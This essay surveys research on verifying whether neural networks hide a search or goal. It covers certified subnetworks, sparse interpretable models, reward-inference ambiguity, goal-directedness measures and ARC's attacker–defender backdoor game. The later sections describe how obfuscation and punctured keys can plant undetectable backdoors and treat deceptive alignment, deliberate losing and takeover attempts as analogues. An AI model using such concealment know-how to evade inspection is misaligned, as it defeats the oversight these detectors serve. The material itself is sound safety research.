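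Agarwal acknowledges that each barrier was already known, and says the new contribution is combining them and showing that each pair of requirements is achievable. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) had argued that a trap with a secret key can keep verification computationally demanding even after any efficient alignment method that preserves a model's capabilities is applied. Gumbau Mezquita derives a similar trilemma from a class of problems thought to be harder than NP. He also cites a later version of Agarwal's paper whose title mentions two independent impossibilities, so Agarwal may have dropped one of the three barriers.

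The theorem therefore adds little to the hardness results, but the classification is useful. Any two of the requirements are easy to meet with a useless procedure. For example, a procedure that rejects every network is sound and fast, and one that accepts every network is fast and misses no aligned ones. A procedure that meets two requirements can be judged by how far it meets the third.

Agarwal gives a verifier that covers a limited range of inputs as an example of a sound and tractable procedure. But limiting the range doesn't make verification easy in the worst case, since the gated route-finder is hard to check even when every switch is 0 or 1. Fast verifiers also have to reject some good networks because their bounds are too loose to prove the property.

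### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues respond to their undecidability theorem by restricting the class of systems. They start with a finite set of models and operations that provably have a property and preserve it when combined. They then admit only systems built from these in finitely many steps. The class is infinite, but every member has the property, so no further check is needed. Halting is the easiest example, since any finite stack of halting layers also halts.

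Most properties of components don't carry over so easily to the whole system. For example, one component might correctly find a route and another might correctly reverse a list, but running one after the other would give the traveller the route backwards. For alignment, Melo and colleagues instead check the final output. A judge program checks each output as the system runs, and the system replaces any rejected output with one the judge accepts. This works for any model that halts, regardless of its internal workings.

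For the same reason, it doesn't reveal whether the network is running a hidden search. If the judge accepts any route that uses only open roads, a network that searches for the shortest route will pass. A judge that accepted only the shortest route would have to work out the shortest distance itself, so the developer would hardly need the network. Melo and colleagues accept that writing the judge is the main difficulty. The filter also takes extra computing time and sometimes replaces a useful answer with a useless one.

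A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that an agent does through a series of individually acceptable outputs. Melo and colleagues would limit how long the agent runs and make it finish in one of about 32 final states, few enough for experts to examine each one.

A certificate can also stop being valid when the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to updates and proves that, for some ways of updating systems, no procedure can always tell in advance whether an update will preserve a safety property. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certificates. But he grants that developers can avoid the theorem by permitting only a small, fixed set of updates, though this somewhat limits the system's ability to improve. They could also stop the system after each update and certify it again, which takes time.

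### Training networks to be readable

Another way to restrict the class is to train networks that people can understand. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

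They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping good performance, and fixed the removed parts at their average values. The remaining subnetworks were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall training loss. The subnetwork for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string.

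Another subnetwork counts nested brackets by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Here, knowing the structure did help predict untested behaviour.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. At that rate, a training run that would normally cost $10 million would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and consider sparse models unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of leading systems. A developer who used only sparse models would fall far behind competitors.

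Ruling out a hidden search would also require understanding the whole model, not just the parts behind 20 chosen tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much of a model can be described one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They counted the weight as interpretable only if the rule also held reliably on new text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparsity helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable description, and a search could be hidden among them. Even for the weights that passed, the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it does.

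Even small subnetworks can misrepresent how the full model works. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* confirms that sparse models usually have smaller subnetworks, but reports that the method for extracting them can find mechanisms the full model doesn't use. One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A subnetwork of about 30 parts got this right more than 95% of the time. In another test, many of the extracted subnetworks failed on a kind of sentence that the extraction had not used, though the full model usually handled it. The post attributes these problems to the extraction method rather than sparse training.

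Because sparse models take more compute, Gao and colleagues suggest using them to explain ordinary models. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they edited the sparse model's activations to change the type of quotation mark and translated the edit across, the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark changed too. They propose training such a pair on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking.

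But the sparse model might reach the same outputs by a different method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes this happening with another kind of replacement model. In a toy problem with a known mechanism, the replacement matched the behaviour but turned multi-step computations into sums of single steps. A replacement like this could make the Searcher look more like the Table.

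### Guarantees over a region of inputs

Hadad and colleagues keep ordinary networks and limit the inputs. Their proofs that a subnetwork matches the full network, to within a set tolerance, throughout a small region take far longer than the usual checks on sampled inputs, but the results are much more reliable:

| Image set | Time with sampling | Time with proof | Sampled subnetworks that held throughout the region |
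|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% |

The proven subnetworks held every time and were only slightly larger than those found by sampling, with an average of about 19 parts on CIFAR-10 compared with 16.

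These tests set the removed parts to zero, a value they may never take in practice. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee, that the subnetwork still works when the removed parts take any values they could have within the region. Under certain conditions, both guarantees together ensure that adding parts to a working subnetwork never breaks it. Removing parts one at a time then ends with a subnetwork from which no group of parts can be removed without breaking it.

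They can also find a lower bound on the size of the smallest working subnetwork by looking for groups of parts such that every working subnetwork needs at least one part from each group. If three such groups share no parts, every working subnetwork has at least three parts. In some runs, this bound equalled the size of the subnetwork they had found, which proved that it was the smallest.

This could give a guarantee about a hidden search. If the proven subnetwork leaves out the search module, the module can't change the output by more than the tolerance anywhere in the region. The developer would still have to check that the subnetwork doesn't contain a search of its own. The main objection is that the input that triggers the search may lie outside the region. In a gated route-finder with 300 switches, a region that fixes 280 of them and leaves 20 free covers about a million of the 10⁹⁰ settings.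 The system could reject any input outside the certified regions, but with regions this small it would reject almost everything. Hadad and colleagues also tested only small vision models.

### Accepting a known error rate

A developer might tolerate some wrong certificates if they knew how often these occurred. The simplest approach is to test a network on n inputs drawn at random from the distribution it will face. If the network fails on a fraction ε of such inputs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−εn). When no test fails, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

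Three million tests without a failure put the failure rate below one in a million, but a system that answers a billion questions a day could still fail 1,000 times daily. The bound also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in deployment and that the network can't distinguish between the two. Agarwal considers such results useful as long as nobody presents them as certificates.

A detector that reads weights needs a different error rate, measured across networks. If researchers plant a search in 300 networks and the detector finds every one, the same calculation shows that it misses fewer than about 1% of searches planted that way. Searches that arise on their own may be harder to find. ARC's estimates also give up soundness, since they come without proof, and nobody has yet measured their error rate on large trained networks.

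Insisting on soundness can also make a detector much harder to learn. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers programs that learn to check the reasoning of language models. Suppose one of 1,000 candidate checkers is correct, and the learner finds out the right verdict after each attempt. If it follows the majority of the candidates that have been right so far, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most about ten mistakes. A learner that must never accept faulty reasoning has to reject a piece of reasoning whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. In the worst case, each wrong rejection eliminates only one candidate, so the learner can make 999 mistakes.

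A search detector that is allowed a few errors might be similarly quick to learn, but if it makes ten mistakes, one of them could be wrongly certifying the only network that matters.

### Exhaustive checks of small parts

Giving up tractability leaves methods that are always right but slow. A verifier can try every input. A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each, so a verifier can instead check a simple property region by region. Checking by region covers infinitely many inputs, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

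Brute force is practical for small parts of a network. A computer that can run a part a billion times a second would take about 18 minutes to try every combination of 40 binary inputs, and 36 years for 60 inputs. The 2⁸⁰ steps that Melo and colleagues suggest as a limit would take a million such computers 38 years.

Sparse networks could help because their parts have few connections. In the model from Gao and colleagues, the four components that handle quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network. If these were all on-or-off inputs, a computer could try every combination in 37 minutes. But Gao and colleagues found that some signals also carry information in their strength. With 16 bits per connection, there would be 2⁶⁵⁶ combinations.

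An exhaustive check can prove that a gate never opens if the gate depends on few enough inputs, but it can't rule out a search spread across many parts. Each block of the Searcher only adds road lengths and keeps the shorter of two routes. A developer could check each of these operations completely without finding anything suspicious, because the search comes from how the blocks work together. Checking all the blocks together again takes exponential time.

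## Can a network's target be identified at all?

Exhaustive checking is slow, and it may still fail to identify a network's target. Several targets may fit a complete record of what the network does on every input, and more computation cannot determine which one is correct.

### Planners and rewards

The standard argument comes from research on learning what people want by watching what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into two parts. A reward function R scores every action in every situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

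Even if an observer knows the whole policy π and has nothing left to learn from watching, every reward function is compatible with π when combined with a suitable planner. One such planner ignores its reward function and always returns π.

For example, suppose two roads join a pair of junctions. The north road is shorter on ordinary days, and the south road is shorter when roadworks force a detour on the north one. A route-finder always takes the shorter road. Here are three ways to decompose its policy:

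| Decomposition | Score for the shorter road | Score for the longer road | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | −1 | Takes the road with the higher score |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 1 | Takes the road with the lower score |
| Indifferent, with a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Goes north on ordinary days and south during roadworks, whatever the scores |

All three take the same road every day, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. They would behave differently if someone kept each reward but replaced the planner with a rational one. With R, the route-finder would keep taking the same road. With −R, it would take the longer road, and with the zero reward it would have no reason to prefer either.

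Armstrong and Mindermann worried about this kind of replacement because an AI that infers a person's reward function might then maximize it. They use an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the planner, any policy the AI follows could do badly. Under some reward function, the policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

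The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest decomposition. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that exist for every policy:

- the indifferent planner, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
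- an anti-greedy planner, with the negative of that reward.

A short program can build each of these from the policy. In the other direction, any compatible pair yields the policy as soon as one applies the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the simplest possible. (This assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short. One could design a language that gives the intended pair a one-character name, but that would be cheating.)

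Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is usually more complex than the degenerate pairs. For a human, it would have to specify every bias, including how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. They offer this only as a conjecture, and it is the weaker half of their argument because a complicated pair may still be the shortest way to produce a complicated policy. The Searcher's road lengths and its method for comparing routes probably take less space to write down than its 2,450 routes. If so, the shortest program for its policy contains something like the intended planner and reward, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they must include that program.

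Simplicity still can't determine the sign of the reward. For any compatible pair (p, R), negating the reward and having the planner negate it back gives another compatible pair, with almost no increase in program length. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, such as that people are roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share some assumptions of this kind.

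### What the weights add

A developer can also look inside the network. Describing the Searcher as following an indifferent habit requires adding that the habit depends on the stored road lengths exactly as a comparison would. The Table does not score options, so the indifferent description fits it well. When a network computes a value for each option and compares those values, its structure favours a decomposition in which the values guide its choice over one in which it is indifferent.

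The sign remains a matter of labelling. We can call the route length that the Searcher computes a cost and its planner rational, or call the length a reward and the planner anti-rational. The choice of label doesn't affect predictions, since under either description the network avoids long roads, even after someone edits their lengths. The choice becomes dangerous only if someone extracts the "reward" and gives it to another planner.

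The labelling problem is more serious in systems with many parts. The forum post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes white-box access from *structured* white-box access, which also includes labels showing which modules hold beliefs, which hold preferences and which select actions. The labels don't follow from the algorithm. Someone could swap "beliefs" and "preferences" if both modules have the same connections to the rest, or could count almost the whole system as the action selector, leaving "preferences" as a wire that passes information along. The second labelling is equivalent to the indifferent planner and is favoured on simplicity grounds because it has fewer boundaries to specify.

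The post's remedy is to add assumptions about preferences, for instance that they change more slowly than beliefs. One commenter questions whether preferences need to be a module at all, since they might be a function that only an onlooker computes from many parameters. Another is more hopeful that an AI would find it useful to separate preferences from the rest, because two hockey teams switching ends are easier to describe if we separate what each team wants from how it plays. The post's author treats this as an empirical question.

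Even the claim that a network compares options depends on how we are allowed to read its activations. Interpretability researchers often test such claims through *causal abstraction*. They propose an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as "length of the northern route", and look for a map from the network's activations to those variables. They then replace one variable's value with its value from another input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network passes this test for any algorithm that computes the same outputs. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Roughly speaking, the map can then recover the input from the activations and run the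 algorithm on it.

If the Table meets the theorem's assumptions, one could therefore "find" the Searcher's algorithm in it. This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models that had random weights, and so had learned nothing, for an algorithm that works out which of two named people is the recipient in a sentence. With a flexible enough map, the models passed 100% of the time.

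Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, but there is evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough as training went on, which suggests judging an algorithm by how simple a map it needs. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. The problem also arises with ordinary maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several subnetworks that reproduce the same behaviour, several interpretations of one subnetwork, and several algorithms that pass causal tests on one network.

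### Formal measures of goal-directedness

A formal measure can make the necessary assumptions explicit. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In the simplest case, a system in situation s chooses once among k options, and a utility function U scores each option d. The hypothesis that it pursues U with competence β predicts option d with probability

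π_β(d | s) = exp(βU(s, d)) / Σ exp(βU(s, d′)),

where the sum covers all the options d′. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes certain. MEG chooses the β that predicts best:

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s)] − log(1/k).

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it misses. The best β is log 2, which gives a move towards the cheese probability 0.8. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

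A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MEG therefore treats R and −R alike. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance, which would settle the sign through a normative assumption. They also describe an earlier measure, by Laurent Orseau and others, that computes the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than "just a device". Comparing these two possibilities resembles choosing between the rational and indifferent decompositions.

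If the goal is unknown, an algorithm can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. It must be able to run different policies in the environment, and if the class consists of neural networks, it may find only a lower bound on that score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with a cliff, using policies that were optimal for a known reward. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone. The measure correctly detected that the policies had a goal, but the best-fitting goal was narrower than the one that had produced them.

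One of their theorems points to a similar problem. If a system's choices affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, its score for the intermediate state is at least as high as its score for the outcome, when one considers all utility functions over each. A system that pursues an outcome next week therefore also appears to pursue any intermediate state it needs tomorrow. This makes it easier to detect that a system has goals, but harder to tell its final goal from its means.

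The score also depends on which variables the investigator chooses. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, so measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be pointless. If the investigator leaves out the variable a system is directed towards, the score may be misleadingly low. MEG depends only on behaviour, so it gives the Table and the Searcher the same score. MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend it to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input.

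*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) proposes to measure how agent-like a system is by comparing it with an ideal agent, which sustains itself by balancing curiosity with empowerment. It converts the behaviour of both into standardized reward functions and measures the distance between them. The paper suggests that this might help detect unwanted inner optimization. But a short distance would not identify the system's target, and converting behaviour into a reward function requires an assumption about the planner.

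Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reject the idea that measures of goal-directedness reveal an objective property. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and argue that a score shows only how well a chosen model fits the system. To test whether goals can be detected in weights, they also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. A second classifier, trained to tell from the weights which task each network had learned, did no better than chance.

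Rajcic and Søgaard's point about competing descriptions is sound, but their experiment adds little to it. Running the networks on examples from both tasks might well have distinguished them, so the result may reflect the second classifier more than the networks. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier's limitations might explain the result. They prefer to observe how systems behave in realistic simulations, but that means giving up the search for evidence a system can't control when it recognises a test.

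### Asking about outcomes instead

Christiano proposes estimating the probability of outcomes instead of identifying what a network is trying to do. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked how ARC's methods would reveal that a chess network had decided not to play well in certain situations. Christiano replied that the word "trying" would never appear in the output. A developer would ask how likely the network is to win a particular game, and the estimate would be lower when it wasn't trying, because a good explanation has to include whatever makes it lose. For a takeover attempt, the developer would ask how likely an investigation is to find something horribly wrong, and that probability would jump when the attempt began.

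This avoids the ambiguity between planners and rewards. All three decompositions of the route-finder's policy imply that it takes the shorter road with probability 1, so an estimator doesn't have to choose between them. It also doesn't need a definition of search. But the probability alone doesn't explain a loss, since a low chance of winning could mean the network isn't trying or its position is bad. Christiano expects that a good explanation would also help developers find changes that make deliberate losing less likely.

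A commenter in the same discussion objects that the weights don't determine which outcomes are bad. Whether an employee has served a manager's intent depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether there was a chance to ask. Similarly, following an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, and a complete explanation of a network's computation would not show which it was. The commenter accepts that the approach could work for properties people can specify exactly, such as whether a system took an irreversible action without confirmation.

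The objection is correct about the weights, but Christiano's proposal relies on human investigators to judge what is bad. They may miss something, and Christiano admits that a model could take over in a way that no investigation would notice. He suggests asking what a large investigation would find if people shut down all the AI systems at the most damning moment. He thinks being able to answer such questions would provide most of what is needed, but calls it far from bulletproof.

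A further question concerns the world itself, beyond what investigators would see. In the vault example, developers care about the diamond, not the camera images. Christiano would like to define the diamond's presence as whatever causes certain regularities in the observations, but says his account of why this should work is far from complete. Another commenter points out that a mechanism labelled "diamond" might instead track pictures of diamonds, or the habits of the people who labelled the training data.

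Someone also has to choose which situations to ask about. If a route-finder receives the length and speed limit of every road, they can tell whether it minimizes distance or travel time only if they think to ask about a town with a fast road.

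## Can gradient descent produce a search that is hidden from inspection?

A developer can identify a target from a network's weights only if they can read the relevant structure in them. Deliberate obfuscation can prevent this, but that matters for detectors in practice only if gradient descent could hide a search without anyone intending it.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study concealment from the defender's side. A *backdoor* is a change that makes a function behave differently on a rare input, called the *trigger*. All the functions in their game return 0 or 1 and belong to an agreed class, such as circuits of a certain size:

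1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, picks a second function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender can read the whole function and has to say which case it is.

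In the gated route-finder, f could be a version whose gate never opens, and f* a version whose gate opens for one setting of the switches. The defender only has to judge the setting they are given. Christiano and colleagues chose this easier task because cryptographers had already shown how to plant backdoors that no efficient defender can detect from the network alone.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would always win. They could take two equally ordinary functions that disagree on some input and call either one the original. The attacker must also choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise, if the class contains the functions that return 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could make f return 1 only on x* and f* return 1 only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would almost always see a function that returns 0 on the given input, and so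 could not tell the cases apart.

### Defence by relearning

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* of the class. This is the size d of the largest set of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, functions that return 1 for numbers above some threshold and 0 otherwise have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. According to ARC, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of weights.

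Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times dε, or a half, whichever is larger. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender's winning strategy is to run the suspect function on random inputs, learn from its answers, and predict the answer for the given input. If the suspect function is f*, the examples will probably all come from inputs where f and f* agree. The prediction then matches f, and its disagreement with f* reveals the trigger. For instance, if d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, a batch of about 200,000 examples has at least an 80% chance of avoiding every input where the functions disagree, and the best learner's error rate is then at most 0.5%. By taking a majority vote over many batches, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

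When ε is above about 1/d, the attacker can use d inputs for which the class allows every pattern of answers, and flip the answer only on the trigger. The class allows the new pattern just as it allowed the old one, so relearning doesn't help.

### Defence in polynomial time

The learning method in that proof can take exponential time. But if the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, which makes the defence efficient too.

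The converse fails, at least if programs can consult a shared source of random answers, because a class of functions can then be easy to defend but hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues build a class of 2ⁿ functions with random outputs, which no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by always answering "original". This class is contrived, and they don't yet have a natural example.

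Polynomial-size circuits, however, have no efficient defence if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist. The attack uses a special kind of pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker can *puncture* this key at x*, so that it still computes every other output but gives no usable clue about the output at x*. The attacker makes f by obfuscating a program that contains the full key, and f* by obfuscating one that contains the punctured key and the wrong answer for x*.

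A third program could store the punctured key and the right answer for x*. It would compute the same function as f, so after obfuscation no efficient defender could tell it from f. It would differ from f* only in one stored bit, and someone who has only the punctured key can't tell whether that bit is right. An efficient defender therefore can't distinguish f from f*, even with the entire circuit and the trigger. This goes further than the result about the obfuscated Table and Searcher, because f and f* give different outputs on x*, while the Table and Searcher always returned the same routes.

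### Catching a trigger in a decision tree

For decision trees, a much simpler defence works. Suppose a tree with 1,000 leaves reports whether a journey crosses the old bridge by testing whether roads are closed, one at a time. Each road is closed half the time, independently of the others, so a leaf k tests deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. The defender counts the tests the tree performs on an input and raises the alarm if there are 17 or more.

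False alarms are rare. Each leaf at that depth receives at most 2⁻¹⁷ of the inputs, so 1,000 such leaves receive less than 0.8% in total.

To see why the alarm catches the trigger, suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth k in f and a leaf at depth k* in f*. Any input that matches x* on every road tested along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree on it too. The paths test at most k + k* roads, so f and f* disagree on at least 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs. If ε is one in ten billion, k + k* must be at least 34. Because f has only 1,000 leaves and the trigger is random, there is a more than 99% chance that k is at most 16. In that case k* is at least 18, and the defender raises the alarm.

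Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defence because it uses how the tree computes its answer. The defence runs the tree only on the given input, whereas a learning algorithm would need many examples.

Thomas Read found a logical formula that defeats one extension of this idea, which is to check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. The formula agrees with "xₙ and xₙ₋₁" on every input except one. Written plainly, such a formula has a part that outputs 1 only if the first n − 1 bits are all 1, and this rare event would reveal the trigger. Read's version nests the operations so that, on random inputs, every gate receives every combination at least one-eighth of the time. The formula is short and uses no cryptography, so hiding a trigger from a simple check doesn't require an obfuscator. A better defence might rewrite the formula before checking it.

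### Where the analogy with deception breaks

ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The original function f stands for a cooperative model, f* for a deceptive one, and the trigger for an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Assuming a small ε is reasonable because training would correct a model that often misbehaved on the training data.

A deceptive model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about whether it was still in training, so it is not reasonable to assume a random trigger. Relearning works in the game because a random trigger probably has no effect on the other examples, but a new network trained to imitate a deceptive model might learn the same policy for the same reasons. ARC also worries that methods which favour simpler or more general networks could favour deceptive ones, since planning towards a goal is a very general strategy.

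Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that averages the answers of many functions close to the suspect one. They find it more promising because it performs almost as well in theory and might not require training a new network from scratch. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a different game, in which the attacker chooses specific inputs but doesn't control the distribution. It calls the two definitions incomparable, so a guarantee in one game doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

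The analogy also overstates what training can do, because the attacker can write down any circuit in the class, while gradient descent has to reach its final weights in small steps.

### What gradient descent can learn

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that this restriction need not matter if someone designs the network for the purpose. For any efficient algorithm that learns from examples, they construct a polynomial-size network and starting weights such that stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights after each example, carries out the algorithm's steps and uses the weights as memory. The trained network is almost as accurate as the original algorithm. The starting weights don't depend on which function the network has to learn, and the construction tolerates small errors in the updates.

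So gradient descent doesn't by itself rule out a hidden search. In principle, the emulated algorithm could learn to find routes, obfuscate the result and erase its working. But whoever designed the starting weights would have supplied the obfuscator, so the concealment would still be deliberate.

Ordinary training starts from random weights, which makes some simple functions very hard to learn. The standard example is a *parity*, which equals 1 when an odd number of bits in some chosen subset are 1. The subset is easy to find with algebra, because each example gives a linear equation modulo 2. Gradient descent instead makes small changes that improve the network's answers on average. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so unless the network already resembles the right one, the average gradient is nearly the same whichever parity is correct.

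Abbe and Sandon show that even a tiny amount of noise then hides the difference. With this noise, if each update averages over all possible inputs, no choice of starting weights lets a polynomial-size network learn a random parity of n bits noticeably better than chance within 2^(n/10) steps, for large n. By symmetry, random starting weights fail on a typical fixed parity. Parities of small subsets are easier to learn because there are fewer of them, with 161,700 ways to choose 3 bits out of 100 compared with about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that random starting weights also fail when each update uses a single example.

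Whether gradient descent learns a function can depend on how the starting weights are chosen. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) studies the parity of all the input bits. A two-layer ReLU network learns this parity perfectly if its first-layer weights start as random choices of 1 and −1. If they are drawn from a bell curve instead, gradient descent does no better than guessing in any polynomial number of steps. The 1 and −1 weights help because, when the input bits are also written as 1 and −1, each hidden unit's weighted sum determines how many of its terms are −1, and that number gives the parity up to a sign.

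A gate that depended on a large, arbitrary parity of the switches would therefore probably never develop in ordinary training. This is some reassurance about cryptographic triggers, but it doesn't cover every hidden search. The trigger could be easy to learn, like a date. The route-finding is learnable too, and a network may do it in a tangled way that nobody can read. The limits on training restrict which functions a network can learn, but they don't ensure that it computes those functions in a readable way.

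### Conditions that training installs through labels

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more general argument about backdoors that enter through training labels. Suppose an attacker adds examples that teach a network to misbehave exactly when a secret condition holds. If this works, the network has learned the condition from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training procedure and get a network that recognises it. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to install a condition that no efficient algorithm can learn.

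Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two conditions that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rates rose together as they received more examples. When finding the key meant solving a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The argument is convincing for this kind of attack, but a developer who suspects deceptive alignment has no labelled triggers, and the model may never have misbehaved during training. Kaneko's defender also ends up with a second network that recognises triggers, and that network may be as hard to read as the first. The proof covers reconstructing the condition that triggers a known backdoor, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting whether a backdoor exists.

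Developers might also hide a search by accident, because training a network against a detector, or keeping only the networks that pass it, may favour structure that the detector misses.

### How unreadable are trained weights?

Nobody appears to have found anything like cryptographic obfuscation in an ordinarily trained network. But trained networks are often hard to understand, and ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection released in 2026, shows that even tiny ones can be. One network in the collection, with 432 weights and 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy.

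ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons compute. One stores the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and others compute similar maximums that leave out a different number. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into an estimate of accuracy that competes with sampling. The largest network in the collection that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

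This is more a warning about current methods than evidence of obfuscation. ARC's standard is demanding, since an explanation has to account for the network's accuracy and not just describe some of its parts. A secure obfuscator would also have hidden the five neurons that ARC could read, and the Sokoban planner, which is far larger, was mostly readable. Still, a network can be unreadable to its developer in practice even if its obscurity isn't cryptographic.

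### What would settle the question

A proof that ordinary training on some natural task produces networks with a search that no efficient detector can find would confirm the pessimistic view, even if the proof assumed that a standard problem such as factoring is hard. The optimistic view would be confirmed by an efficient detector that provably works on whatever gradient descent produces from random starting weights. ARC suggests working towards such results by changing the rules of the game between attacker and defender, for example by requiring the original function to come from training on data, or by limiting the attacker's computing budget.

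A smaller open problem is whether circuits of logarithmic depth have an efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues single out these circuits because, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn them. A defence would show that inspection can succeed on a natural class where relearning fails. It would also cover the shallow circuits in TC⁰, since each has an equivalent circuit of logarithmic depth.

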